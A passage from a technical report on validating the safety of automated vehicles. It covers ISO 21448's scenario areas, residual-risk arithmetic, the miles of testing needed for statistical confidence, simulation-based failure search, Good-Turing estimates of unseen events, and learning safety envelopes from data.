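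An insufficiency has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, perhaps a sign just beyond a crest, directly in the radar's line of sight. The same system may work well on every other stretch of road. Even at the crest, the braking causes harm only if another vehicle is following closely and its driver cannot stop in time.

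Triggering conditions can be very specific. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) mentions heavy woollen coats, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. It also describes software that detects a person on a skateboard, classifies the person as a pedestrian, and then discards the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian.

### Four areas and three goals

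That 2019 document, ISO/PAS 21448, was a forerunner of the full standard and was intended mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance. It numbers the four regions in the example from this report's first section and sets a goal for three of them.

| Area | Scenarios | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known safe | Maximise or maintain |
| 2 | Known unsafe | Shrink to an acceptably small level by technical measures |
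| 3 | Unknown unsafe | Shrink as far as possible with an acceptable level of effort |
| 4 | Unknown safe | None |

Engineers work towards these goals in a loop. They specify the function, list the hazards it could cause and look for events that could trigger them. After modifying the design, they test it in the known unsafe scenarios and search for unknown ones, using methods described in the next section. If too much risk remains, they modify the design again.

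ISO mentions Area 4 only for completeness. Its scenarios cause no harm, so a process for reducing risk can ignore them, but they matter to anyone who wants a larger envelope. In the earlier example, 20 of the 70 safe conditions were in Area 4, and the car's maker could not justify operating in any of them. Under the 2019 goals, engineers move such a condition into Area 1 only as a by-product of searching for hazards.

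### The 2022 standard and its successor

The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022. It covers all levels of driving automation, clarifies how hazards lead to harm, and adds a chapter on what makers must do after customers start using the function. It also restates the goals in terms of probability. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises them, makers should reduce the probability that known or unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour until that probability is acceptable.

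Regulators also rely on the standard. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, note that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard. German rules accept compliance with the standard as a sufficient sign that a safety assessment is state of the art.

ISO registered a project for a second edition of the standard on 14 October 2025 and began a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft's published scope is still the same as that of the 2022 edition, which remains current.

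### Discovering, improving and restricting

Suppose the car in the earlier example at first operates in all 100 conditions. Its engineers discover 5 of the 20 unknown unsafe conditions, which raises the number of known unsafe conditions from 10 to 15. They then improve the car so that it is safe in 6 of the 15, and stop it from operating in the other 9.

| After this step | Known safe | Known unsafe | Unknown safe | Unknown unsafe | Car operates in | Unsafe share of operation |
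|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 30% |
| Discover 5 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 100 | 30% |
| Improve 6 | 56 | 9 | 20 | 15 | 100 | 24% |
| Exclude 9 | 56 | 9 | 20 | 15 | 91 | 16% |

Engineers have to find an unsafe condition before they can fix or exclude it, though finding it does not by itself make the car safer. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that looks for such conditions for a robot navigating in simulation. The software generates layouts with features such as clutter, blocked views and narrow passages. If the robot breaks a safety limit, the software flags the layout as an Area 3 scenario. Engineers then reclassify it as Area 2 and develop a remedy that moves it into Area 1.

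Improvement is the only step that makes the car more capable, increasing the number of conditions in which it is safe from 70 to 76. It can also introduce hazards, since a radar filter that ignores drink cans might also ignore something that matters. ISO therefore asks engineers to repeat the tests for known hazardous triggers for every new release.

Excluding the last 9 conditions reduces the unsafe share of operation from 24 to 16 per cent, but the number of conditions in which the car is safe stays at 76. If the engineers had skipped the improvement and excluded all 15 known unsafe conditions, the unsafe share would have been almost as low, at 15 out of 85, or 18 per cent, but the car would have been safe in six fewer conditions.

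Under ISO's 2019 goals, engineers may move a hazardous scenario into Area 1 either by improving the function or by restricting its use or performance. Taken literally, this rule would let a maker put every scenario in Area 1 by never allowing the car to be driven. The rule makes more sense for driver assistance. If lane markings fade and a lane-keeping system reduces its steering, the driver is still steering, so the scenario can be safe.

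If the maker has excluded snow and a snowstorm begins halfway through a trip, a car without a driver has to recognise the excluded condition and respond safely. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety should include an acceptable response when an unforeseen event forces the car out of its operational design domain at short notice.

Restricting performance can also make safe scenarios unsafe. In ISO's worked example, radar echoes from manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans can cause an emergency brake to stop the car needlessly. The engineers limit how hard or how long it may brake, which makes a needless stop less dangerous. But if the braking car from the first section starts 25 metres from a real obstacle at 20 metres per second, it needs to brake at 8 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. If its braking is limited to 5, it hits the obstacle at about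 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h.

The engineers in ISO's example eliminate every known cause of needless braking except a moving drink can. They assume this scenario is rare enough to accept, so the car goes on sale with it still in Area 2.

### What "maximise" could mean

In 2019 ISO suggested that readers imagine the size of an area as the proportion of scenarios in it. The 2022 edition specifies that size represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, according to Reichenbächer and colleagues. But the count depends on how finely engineers divide the scenarios. If they split one known-safe scenario, such as a dry motorway by day, into 51 slightly different ones, the known-safe share can rise from 50 out of 100 to 100 out of 150 without any change to the car.

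Engineers can avoid this by weighting each condition by its share of driving time, since the 51 pieces together take up as much time as the original. But time inside the envelope is not the same as useful operation, because a car may need to stay inside it for a whole trip.

The three measures can rank designs differently. Suppose that 10 common conditions each take up 8 per cent of driving time, and the other 20 per cent is split equally among 90 rare ones. Design A is known to be safe in 5 common conditions and 45 rare ones, and design B is known to be safe in 9 common conditions and 9 rare ones.

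The common conditions that A lacks all involve driving after dark, so it can still finish most daytime trips, which might be 45 per cent of all trips. B lacks only one common condition, turning across oncoming traffic, but if 70 per cent of trips include such a turn, B can finish at most 30 per cent.

| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions known to be safe | 50 | 18 |
| Driving time in those conditions | 50% | 74% |
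| Trips finished without leaving them | 45% | 30% at most |

A has the larger envelope by count and by trips, but B has the larger one by driving time. None of these measures accounts for how severe the failures outside the envelope are. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes the aim as increasing the proportion of safe scenarios while keeping the system reasonably available. It would probably be better to fix a limit on risk instead and maximise useful operation within it. A maker would then gain nothing by splitting scenarios into smaller ones, and would lose useful operation by excluding any.

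Measuring useful operation requires data that makers often lack. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to use recordings from customers' cars to estimate how often scenarios occur. Even good estimates may not apply to a new system, because the system influences which scenarios it encounters. Putze and colleagues point out that a car whose route planner prioritises motorways will be behind trucks more often.

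### A passed test and its neighbours

Each of the 100 conditions was either wholly safe or wholly unsafe, but a real condition covers a range of values. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, give the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses the street at 2 to 6 km/h. Testing every combination of the two speeds, in steps of 10 km/h for the car and 1 km/h for the pedestrian, takes 25 tests.

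Suppose the car passes all 25 tests and its engineers put the whole range in Area 1, but none of the tests varied the height of the sun. Repeating each test at 13 sun heights, from 0 to 60 degrees in steps of 5, would take 325 tests. The car may pass all of these and still fail to detect the pedestrian whenever the sun is between 11 and 13 degrees above the horizon.

This Area 1 contains unsafe cases, so it is not an under-approximation of the true safe set. The engineers could include only the 325 combinations they tested, but the car would almost never meet one of those exactly. To get a useful envelope, they have to generalise from the tests, and the generalisation may be wrong.

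Physics sometimes justifies inferring from one test that untested conditions are also safe. A car that can stop from 20 metres per second within 40 metres can also stop from a lower speed or within a greater distance on the same road, so one test covers a whole region of conditions. The X-59's engineers likewise had a model to rely on between test flights. There is no comparable rule for a camera and a neural network, because a slight change in an image can affect the network's output even when it makes no difference to a person.

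Nobody can measure how much of the unsafe area the tests have missed. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that ISO 21448 lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but no method for determining the size of the hazardous set and no metric for how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. They write that complete coverage is infeasible, but that engineers need to know how complete their scenarios are to calculate the remaining risk. After reviewing 159 articles on generating scenarios, they concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements.

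### How safe is safe

The boundary between Areas 1 and 2 depends on what counts as hazardous behaviour, which ISO 21448 does not define. Putze and colleagues show that the standard's definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on that term. They propose starting from harm and defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a potential source of harm.

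They also criticise how the standard treats degrees of danger. When engineers choose which hazardous events to analyse, they only have to ask whether the severity is zero and whether people can generally control the event. A bruise and a death both count as "not zero". The standard also allows makers to judge all risks qualitatively.

A recent test of a learned driving system shows how much a single safety limit can leave out. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), of the chipmaker NVIDIA, studied Alpamayo R1, a model that takes camera images and produces a planned path and a short written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips and disturbed the images with noise, fog or changes in brightness. They called a noise level safe if it increased the path's average error by less than 15 per cent.

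For all driving, the limit was 50 on their noise scale. Four of the six scenario types with enough data stayed within the 15 per cent at 70, the strongest noise tested, so a general limit of 50 excludes noise levels that were acceptable in those scenarios. The limit for moving right around an obstacle, such as a parked vehicle, was only 30, but this was based on just seven clips. The higher limits are also uncertain, because when the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, the limits for stop signals and intersections reached 70 in only 56 and 58 per cent of the samples, respectively.

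The scenarios that tolerated the most noise did not have the mildest failures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured severity by how far the planned path moved, because the data contained no crashes. The path usually moved much further when a disturbance also changed the model's explanation. Among these cases, 11.8 per cent of those at stop signals fell into the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9 per cent of those in lane keeping, which had the stricter noise limit. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore want an envelope to state both how much noise a scenario tolerates and how often its failures are severe.

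Another difficulty is that the 15 per cent budget is relative to the model's own error on clean images, which averages 1.31 metres in lane keeping and 2.47 metres at stop signals. An average error of 2.8 metres at stop signals can therefore count as safe, while one of 1.6 metres in lane keeping does not. An engineer who applied the same absolute limit to both would draw a different envelope.

### The argument about residual risk

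ISO has a reply to many of these objections. In 2019 it called Areas 1 to 3 a "mental model" for structuring the document, and makers do not have to measure them. Makers must argue that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptably low. They evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing for unknown ones.

For this purpose, Area 1 need not be an under-approximation. It may contain a few unsafe cases if the car meets them rarely enough or they do little enough harm. One criterion ISO suggests, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. A maker may then accept more risk from one hazard in return for less from another. Area 1 could even shrink in some places, so maximising it guides development but is not required for release.

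ISO does not let manufacturers rely on averages alone. If a bridge always makes a car brake excessively, that behavior is unacceptable even if few cars in the fleet drive under the bridge, because a commuter may do so twice a day.

To turn an acceptable level of harm into a target for testing, the 2022 standard offers a formula, which Putze and colleagues examine:

*A* = *R* × *P*(exposed) × *P*(not controlled) × *P*(injury).

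Here *A* is the acceptable rate of injuries and *R* is the tolerable rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as needless hard braking. Suppose the maker accepts one injury per 100 million hours. If another car is close behind in one in ten cases of needless braking, its driver fails to avoid a collision one time in ten, and one collision in ten injures somebody, then *R* is once every 100,000 hours.

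Putze and colleagues object that these factors depend on the system. If the car chooses roads where another vehicle is close behind three times in ten, the tolerable rate falls to one needless stop in 300,000 hours. They add that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour. A needless swerve could cause the same injury, and if the maker allowed each behaviour the full rate, the total rate could be twice what is acceptable.

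Their own version adds up the risk from every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This sum covers Area 2, and it is an upper limit on the total risk only if Area 3 is empty, meaning that harm never arises in any other way. A maker therefore still needs separate evidence about the scenarios nobody has found.

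## Finding unsafe scenarios and estimating those not yet found, 2016 to 2026

A maker can look for unknown hazards by driving the car on public roads until something goes wrong. Engineers don't have to guess the hazards in advance, and the car encounters each condition about as often as customers will. But a good car rarely fails, so most of the driving repeats conditions already known to be safe. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, a test car that drives 100,000 miles has about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it.

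### The zero-failure rule

Engineers can learn something about the failure rate even when the test cars never fail. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose that the miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

A car with this failure rate has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test by luck if e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, which gives

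*n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*.

Three million failure-free miles therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car fails less than once per million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, applied this rule to American roads. Human drivers there had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. The table adds the same calculation for injuries and crashes.

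| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

These distances are minimums because they assume no failures, and real cars do fail. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. That would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

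A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year estimate, but a fleet of that size is closer to a product launch than a test. The public would take the risk before the evidence was available, as it has with the driverless fleets described in a later section.

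### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent is the chance that the test rejects a design just over the permitted failure rate. People easily mistake it for the chance that a car which passed is safe. Suppose makers test 100 designs, of which 90 are just over the permitted rate and 10 fail at a tenth of that rate. The test passes 4 or 5 of the bad designs by luck and 7 or 8 of the good ones, so more than a third of the designs that pass are bad.

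The test can also reject cars that are safer than required. A car with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 3/*p* miles without a failure. A maker can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then requires 4.7/*p* miles, or 435 million in the RAND example.

A maker has to decide how long the test will be and how many deaths it will allow before the test begins. Suppose a maker plans for no deaths in 275 million miles, has one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles. A car whose death rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with either no deaths in 275 million miles or one in 435 million, so its chance of passing rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent.

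### Every update starts a new count

Test miles are direct evidence only about the software version that drove them. If the RAND fleet updated its software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. That distance alone could show only that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate. The other 273 million miles count as evidence about that version only if the maker can show that the updates changed nothing that affects safety.

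A small change to learned software may affect its behaviour in unexpected places. Makers commonly replay old sensor recordings through the new version. But if the new version would have braked earlier, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted. If makers move a camera or replace a radar, the old recordings also no longer match what the new sensors would have picked up.

### Getting more out of each mile

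*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce test driving. It starts from the emergency-braking example in the SOTIF standard, where the hazard is needless braking. The example limits the rate of needless braking to the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions, and uses the zero-failure rule to calculate the test distance.

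The calculation assumes that needless stops occur independently and at a constant average rate, and that the routes cover the relevant scenarios. It uses only 67 per cent confidence, which requires 1.1/*p* miles. At 99 per cent, the distance would be about four times as long.

Some of the reduction in testing comes from the statistics alone. In *Bayesian* methods, engineers begin with a *prior*, which describes what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. A neutral prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives the familiar 3/*p*. Jeffreys' prior, also widely used, gives 1.9/*p* and would cut RAND's 275 million miles to 176 million. This is because it puts more weight on very low failure rates from the start, not because the car is safer. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the neutral prior unless engineers have a standard way to justify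 another.

A more substantial approach splits the hazard into steps. An emergency brake stops the car needlessly when the software wrongly predicts a collision and then acts on the prediction. Engineers can measure the rate of wrong predictions quickly because they are much more common than needless stops.

Suppose the limit is one needless stop per million miles. Showing directly that the software meets it would take 3 million miles of driving. Instead, engineers replay 10,000 recorded wrong predictions, and the software never brakes. They then drive 10,000 new miles and observe ten wrong predictions. Together, these results show with at least 95 per cent confidence that the rate of needless stops is below the limit.

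The method reduces new driving from 3 million miles to 10,000. But if wrong predictions occur once per 1,000 miles, collecting the 10,000 recordings took 10 million miles of earlier driving. The method saves effort only if the maker already has those recordings, and they must be representative of the errors the new system makes. Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to correct for recordings that are not representative.

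*Extreme value analysis* estimates collision rates from near misses. Engineers record how close the car comes to a collision, fit a curve to the closest approaches, and extend it to the point of contact. Researchers who tried this on ordinary driving data got collision rates consistent with accident statistics, from far less driving than the zero-failure rule requires, but the rates depended heavily on how they measured closeness. The method may also miss abrupt detector failures, since a car with such a detector might have no near misses before it crashes.

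Makers could also test on difficult routes and adjust the results afterwards. If awkward junctions make up 5 per cent of normal driving and 50 per cent of test driving, each failure at such a junction counts as a tenth of a failure. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had used this method to reduce the amount of road testing required, partly because a test route differs from normal driving in so many ways.

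They give no overall figure for how much driving the ten methods could save. None of the methods is both widely accepted and fully developed, and none can replace road testing entirely.

### Searching for failures

The zero-failure rule also applies to simulations. If a failure occurs in one in 10,000 possible tests, engineers who choose tests at random need to run about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. At five minutes per simulation, that takes over 100 days on one computer.

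*Falsification* finds such failures faster by using the results of tests that the car passed. Each simulation returns a margin, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian. A search algorithm changes the scenario to reduce the margin and stops when the margin reaches zero.

In the previous section's example, a car failed to detect a pedestrian when the sun was 11 to 13 degrees above the horizon, and tests in steps of 5 degrees missed the problem. Suppose this car stops 4 metres short of the pedestrian with the sun at 25 degrees, 2.5 metres short at 20 and 1 metre short at 15. Because the margin shrinks as the sun gets lower, the search will try lower angles and soon reach 13. But if the car stops 4 metres short at every angle except 11 to 13, the margins don't indicate which angles to try next, and the search does no better than chance. A falsification run that finds nothing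 is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Falsification may also return failures that would almost never happen, such as a pedestrian who changes direction five times in a second. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. Engineers assign a probability to every disturbance at every time step, and the algorithm, often a reinforcement learner, tries to

maximise Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure,

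where *x*ₜ is the disturbance at time *t*. Suppose a crash can result either from three missed detections in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 100, or from one pedestrian movement with a chance of 1 in a billion. The missed detections have a combined chance of 1 in a million, so the algorithm prefers them.

The overall chance of a crash may be higher than that figure, because thousands of other sequences may also end in one. The figure also depends on the probabilities the engineers supplied and on the misses being independent.

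### Searching for the boundary

To define a safety envelope, engineers need to know where safe conditions end, and a list of failures may not show this. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, looked for this boundary for a simulated car driven by Pylot, an open-source driving system. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

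The component under study was the neural network that detects obstacles in camera images. A detection error matters only in some scenarios. For example, if the network misclassifies an animal crossing the road as a pedestrian, the car still stops. The search therefore had to vary the scenario and the network's behaviour together.

A scenario had seven elements, including the road's shape, the weather and the density of pedestrians. The search generated the network's output itself instead of running the real network. This output described up to two obstacles moving across the image, with 11 numbers for each, so each test combined 29 values. The results do not depend on one particular network, so they remain relevant when engineers retrain it, although a real network might never produce some of the generated outputs.

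Sharifi and colleagues used an *evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst, and recombines and randomly changes the rest. Their version evolves scenarios in one population and network outputs in another. It pairs each scenario with several outputs, simulates the pairs, and gives each candidate the score of its best pair. It also keeps a few good but dissimilar candidates for the next round, so that the search does not narrow to similar ones.

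The boundary has to be probabilistic because the same test can have different outcomes. The simulator moves pedestrians at random, and small changes in one network's output can cause large changes in the software that uses it. A safe test may therefore have unsafe neighbours, and two similar tests with opposite outcomes do not necessarily have a boundary between them. Sharifi and colleagues defined the boundary as the places where 10 per cent of neighbouring tests are unsafe.

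The algorithm estimates this percentage from the neighbours it has already simulated. The score is the largest plausible distance between the true percentage and 10 per cent, divided by 0.9 to keep it between 0 and 1. If 2 of 20 neighbours were unsafe, the true share could plausibly be from 3 to 30 per cent, and the score is 0.22. With 20 unsafe out of 200, the range narrows to between 7 and 15 per cent, and the score falls to 0.05. A low score requires both a percentage close to 10 and many simulations nearby.

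They compared their method with random search and with a standard evolutionary algorithm that treats all 29 values as one candidate. Each method was run ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run. The table shows the average number of distinct boundary points each method found, counting points as distinct only if they were more than 20 per cent of the maximum possible distance apart.

| Score below | Random search | Standard algorithm | Two populations |
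|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

The two-population method found two to three times as many points as the standard algorithm at every score limit except the strictest. The standard algorithm did better at that limit, probably because it concentrated its simulations in a few places. The comparison slightly favours the two-population method because the researchers tuned its settings on benchmark problems but used recommended defaults for the standard algorithm. They also tested only one driving system, in one simulator, because the experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing.

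A run-time monitor could use such a boundary to warn that the car is approaching dangerous conditions. But the region inside it is not an under-approximation of the safe set, since up to 10 per cent of tests there may be unsafe. Engineers could choose a stricter threshold, but the zero-failure rule requires 3 million simulations without a failure to show that fewer than one in a million neighbouring tests are unsafe. At five minutes each, those simulations would take 28 years of computing for a single neighbourhood.

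### Edge cases from language models

Language models can propose scenarios from a written description of the system and its surroundings. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the 2026 work on a simulated robot mentioned in the previous section, uses two models that run on a laptop. One writes layouts of obstacles and numbered tiles, and the other criticises them. The robot has to visit the tiles in order without hitting anything. If the robot does badly, the software requests similar layouts. Otherwise, it requests layouts that differ from recent ones.

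The researchers generated 512 layouts this way and 512 with each of two random methods. They ran every layout 50 times because the robot's choices are partly random. The robot failed and collided more often in the language models' layouts. In the worst of these, it collided 89 times across the 50 runs, ran out of time in 15 runs and visited a wrong tile in 7.

The researchers found that the robot got stuck when obstacles crowded its starting point, and that it had trouble reversing because it has no rear sensor. Layouts that looked difficult were not always hazardous. In one where obstacles blocked the most direct routes, the robot completed all 50 runs without a collision.

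The checks on these findings were fairly light. Software validated the format of each layout, and the researchers watched some of the runs. They did not keep the detailed logs, which took up too much disk space, so the explanations come mainly from matching poor scores with the language model's descriptions of its own layouts. Some layouts contained more than the permitted ten obstacles, so some failures may lie outside the conditions the robot has to handle.

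The language models usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random methods varied both numbers. Part of the difference may therefore come from using more obstacles and tiles rather than from arranging them better. A random baseline with the same number of each would have tested this. The random methods also covered the room more evenly, and one of them found a very bad layout by chance.

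### What coverage measures leave out

Engineers use *coverage* to judge whether they have tested enough. They list the attributes that matter, divide each into values, and count how many combinations their tests include. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes and turning left across traffic. It combines them with road, traffic and weather conditions to produce families of test scenarios. The paper describes its list as illustrative and incomplete.

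With four kinds of weather and three kinds of light, the 21 behaviours give 252 combinations. A maker who tests them all has 100 per cent coverage. If someone then adds three types of road surface to the list, the total rises to 756 and the same tests cover a third of it, although the car is as safe as before. Coverage is a percentage of the listed combinations, so it cannot measure how much of the world the list leaves out.

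Even a good list of attributes soon produces too many combinations to test. Ten attributes with four values each give over a million. Engineers often settle for testing every pair of values from different attributes, which may take only about 30 tests. But the fatal crash described in this report's first section depended on a truck's colour, height and angle and the brightness of the sky. If each of these has four values, they form 256 combinations, and 30 tests cover at most 12 per cent of them.

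Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for how much coverage is enough.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A log of real events contains some information about what is missing from it. If one type of event makes up 1 in 1,000 of all events, the chance that it does not appear in a log of 1,000 events is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Engineers cannot apply this formula to types of event they have never thought of, because they don't know how frequent those types are. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that works without knowing these frequencies, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

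Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 events, and 40 of them are of types that appear exactly once. Take one event out of the log and check whether its type appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, this event would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the rest. Repeating this for every event gives 40 surprises in 1,000, because only the types seen once disappear when their event is removed. The *Good-Turing estimate* is therefore

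P(next event is a new type) ≈ *N*₁/*N* = 40/1,000 = 4 per cent,

where *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *N* is the number of events. Engineers do not need to know how many types exist or how common each one is.

The estimate assumes that the next event is drawn independently from the same source as the logged events. It fails if the fleet moves to a snowier city. It can also fail within one city if a single foggy morning contributes 30 similar events, because the repeated types then look more common than they are and the estimate comes out too low.

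The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type of event. If they record the colour of every pedestrian's coat, nearly every event is unique and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. If they use only "pedestrian" and "vehicle", it falls to zero, even though something new could still happen.

The most serious failure occurs when the log omits events. A car that does not detect a cyclist may record nothing, so the types most likely to cause a crash may also be the most likely to be missing. The 4 per cent also covers every new type, harmless or not. Engineers cannot learn about the road by applying the method to scenarios from a search algorithm, because the algorithm selects scenarios for being difficult.

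### Combining search with exposure

A search in simulation can find rare failures, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen on the road. Road driving can measure this, but it may take a great many miles. For example, a search might find two failures. The first needs conditions that arise every 10,000 miles, and the car then fails one time in 100. The second needs conditions that arise once in a billion miles, and the car then always fails. The first looks milder in simulation, but it will happen 1,000 times as often on the road. Even so, a fleet would have to drive about a million miles to see it once.

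Engineers can estimate a car's overall failure rate by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by how often the car fails in it, then adding up the results. They take the frequencies from recorded traffic and the failure rates from tests. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) used a model of this kind in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*. Their simulated car moves between eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, driving fast, and facing a hazard that requires braking. When the car faces a hazard, it may detect it in time, detect it late or miss it.

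They estimated how often the car changes state from recordings of human drivers. The recordings contained 2,870 cases of a car starting to brake at speed on open road, but only two within an intersection. Even a large dataset can thus contain almost no data for a dangerous part of the model. The model also includes only hazards that require braking, so the calculated accident rate leaves out hazards that require swerving.

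The Good-Turing estimate roughly indicates how much any such sum leaves out. If the fleet with 1,000 logged events had one event every 100 miles, it would meet a new type about every 2,500 miles. If the log contains 300 types and the car handled the first encounter with each one safely, the zero-failure rule puts the car's chance of crashing when it meets another new type below about 1 per cent.

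New types alone could therefore cause up to one crash per 250,000 miles, about twice the human rate for all reported crashes. The car may be far safer than that, but 100,000 miles of driving is too little to show it. Searching for more failures would not directly lower this limit, but it would give engineers more to fix before the fleet drove the next 100,000 miles.

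## Learning an envelope from data, 2014 to 2026

Engineers need equations of motion to compute a safe set, but for some machines nobody has equations that are both accurate and simple enough to analyse. They may still have recordings of the machine working normally. In *Safety Envelope for Security*, Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues (2014) built an envelope from such recordings alone to detect *spoofing*, in which an attacker feeds a robot false sensor readings. They had no model of the robot or its sensor noise. Their software looks for combinations of readings that barely vary in normal operation.

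Suppose a robot measures its speed both from its wheels and by satellite. Four pairs of readings, in metres per second, are 5 and 5.1, 10 and 9.9, 15 and 15.1, and 20 and 19.9. The speeds vary a lot, but the two readings never differ by more than 0.1. To find this pattern automatically, the software puts the readings in a matrix *Y*, with one row for each moment, and computes the eigenvectors of *Y*ᵀ*Y*. Each eigenvector *v* is a set of weights for combining the readings, and its eigenvalue λ shows how large the combination gets over the whole recording:

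‖*Yv*‖² = λ.

In the example, one eigenvector is close to the difference between the readings and has an eigenvalue of about 0.02. The other is close to their sum and has an eigenvalue of about 1,498. The software discards every combination with an eigenvalue above 0.2. For each remaining combination, it records the smallest and largest values in the data, and these limits form the envelope.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, keeps the large eigenvalues instead. Here that would limit the sum of the two readings to its recorded range, so a robot travelling at 25 metres per second would set off an alarm just for going faster than it did in the recording. Tiwari and colleagues found that including the large eigenvalues increased false alarms.

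They tested the method on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle, using about 800 seconds of driving. The software divided the driving into five modes, such as standing still, and learned separate limits for each. It missed every satellite-navigation attack when it used a single set of limits for all driving. With five sets, it detected a false shift in position of about 8 metres but missed one of 0.8 metres. One rotation sensor was so noisy that the software missed even an error of 100 radians per second.

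### What safe examples leave out

This envelope over-approximates the states that occur in normal operation, whereas Rueß and Burton define an envelope as an under-approximation of the safe states. A robot driving at full speed towards a wall is inside the first envelope as long as its two speed readings agree. Those limits are fine for detecting spoofing, but using them to decide where the robot may drive would be a serious mistake. Rueß and Burton nevertheless consider such methods promising for constructing safety envelopes from safe behaviour.

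Fitting the limits more tightly to the data would not solve the problem. Suppose drivers travelling at 20 metres per second never came within 60 metres of a stationary obstacle. Their recordings would look the same whether the car needed 25 metres to stop or 55. A boundary set at 60 metres would therefore reflect the drivers' habits, and the recordings could not show whether a boundary at 50 metres would be safe.

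To locate the boundary, engineers need examples of failure, a physical model, or an assumption about how quickly safety can change between tested and untested conditions. With such an assumption, a machine can explore new conditions while staying safe.

### Growing a safe set from a seed

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this kind of *safe exploration*. An engineer might use it to tune a drone's controller, where a bad setting could crash the drone. Each setting has an unknown safety score, and trying the setting gives a noisy measurement of that score. A setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold *h*.

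SafeOpt starts from a *seed*, one or more settings already known to be safe, and repeats four steps:

1. Fit a *Gaussian process* to the measurements. This statistical model gives every setting an expected score and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the settings already tried. The algorithm uses both to calculate a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* on each score.
2. Certify a new setting *x*′ if some certified setting *x* satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L* · distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*. Here *L* is the most that the score can change per unit of distance.
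3. Find the certified settings that might enlarge the set, by repeating the test in step 2 with the upper bound *u* in place of ℓ. Also find those that might have the best score.
4. Try whichever of these settings has the most uncertain score.

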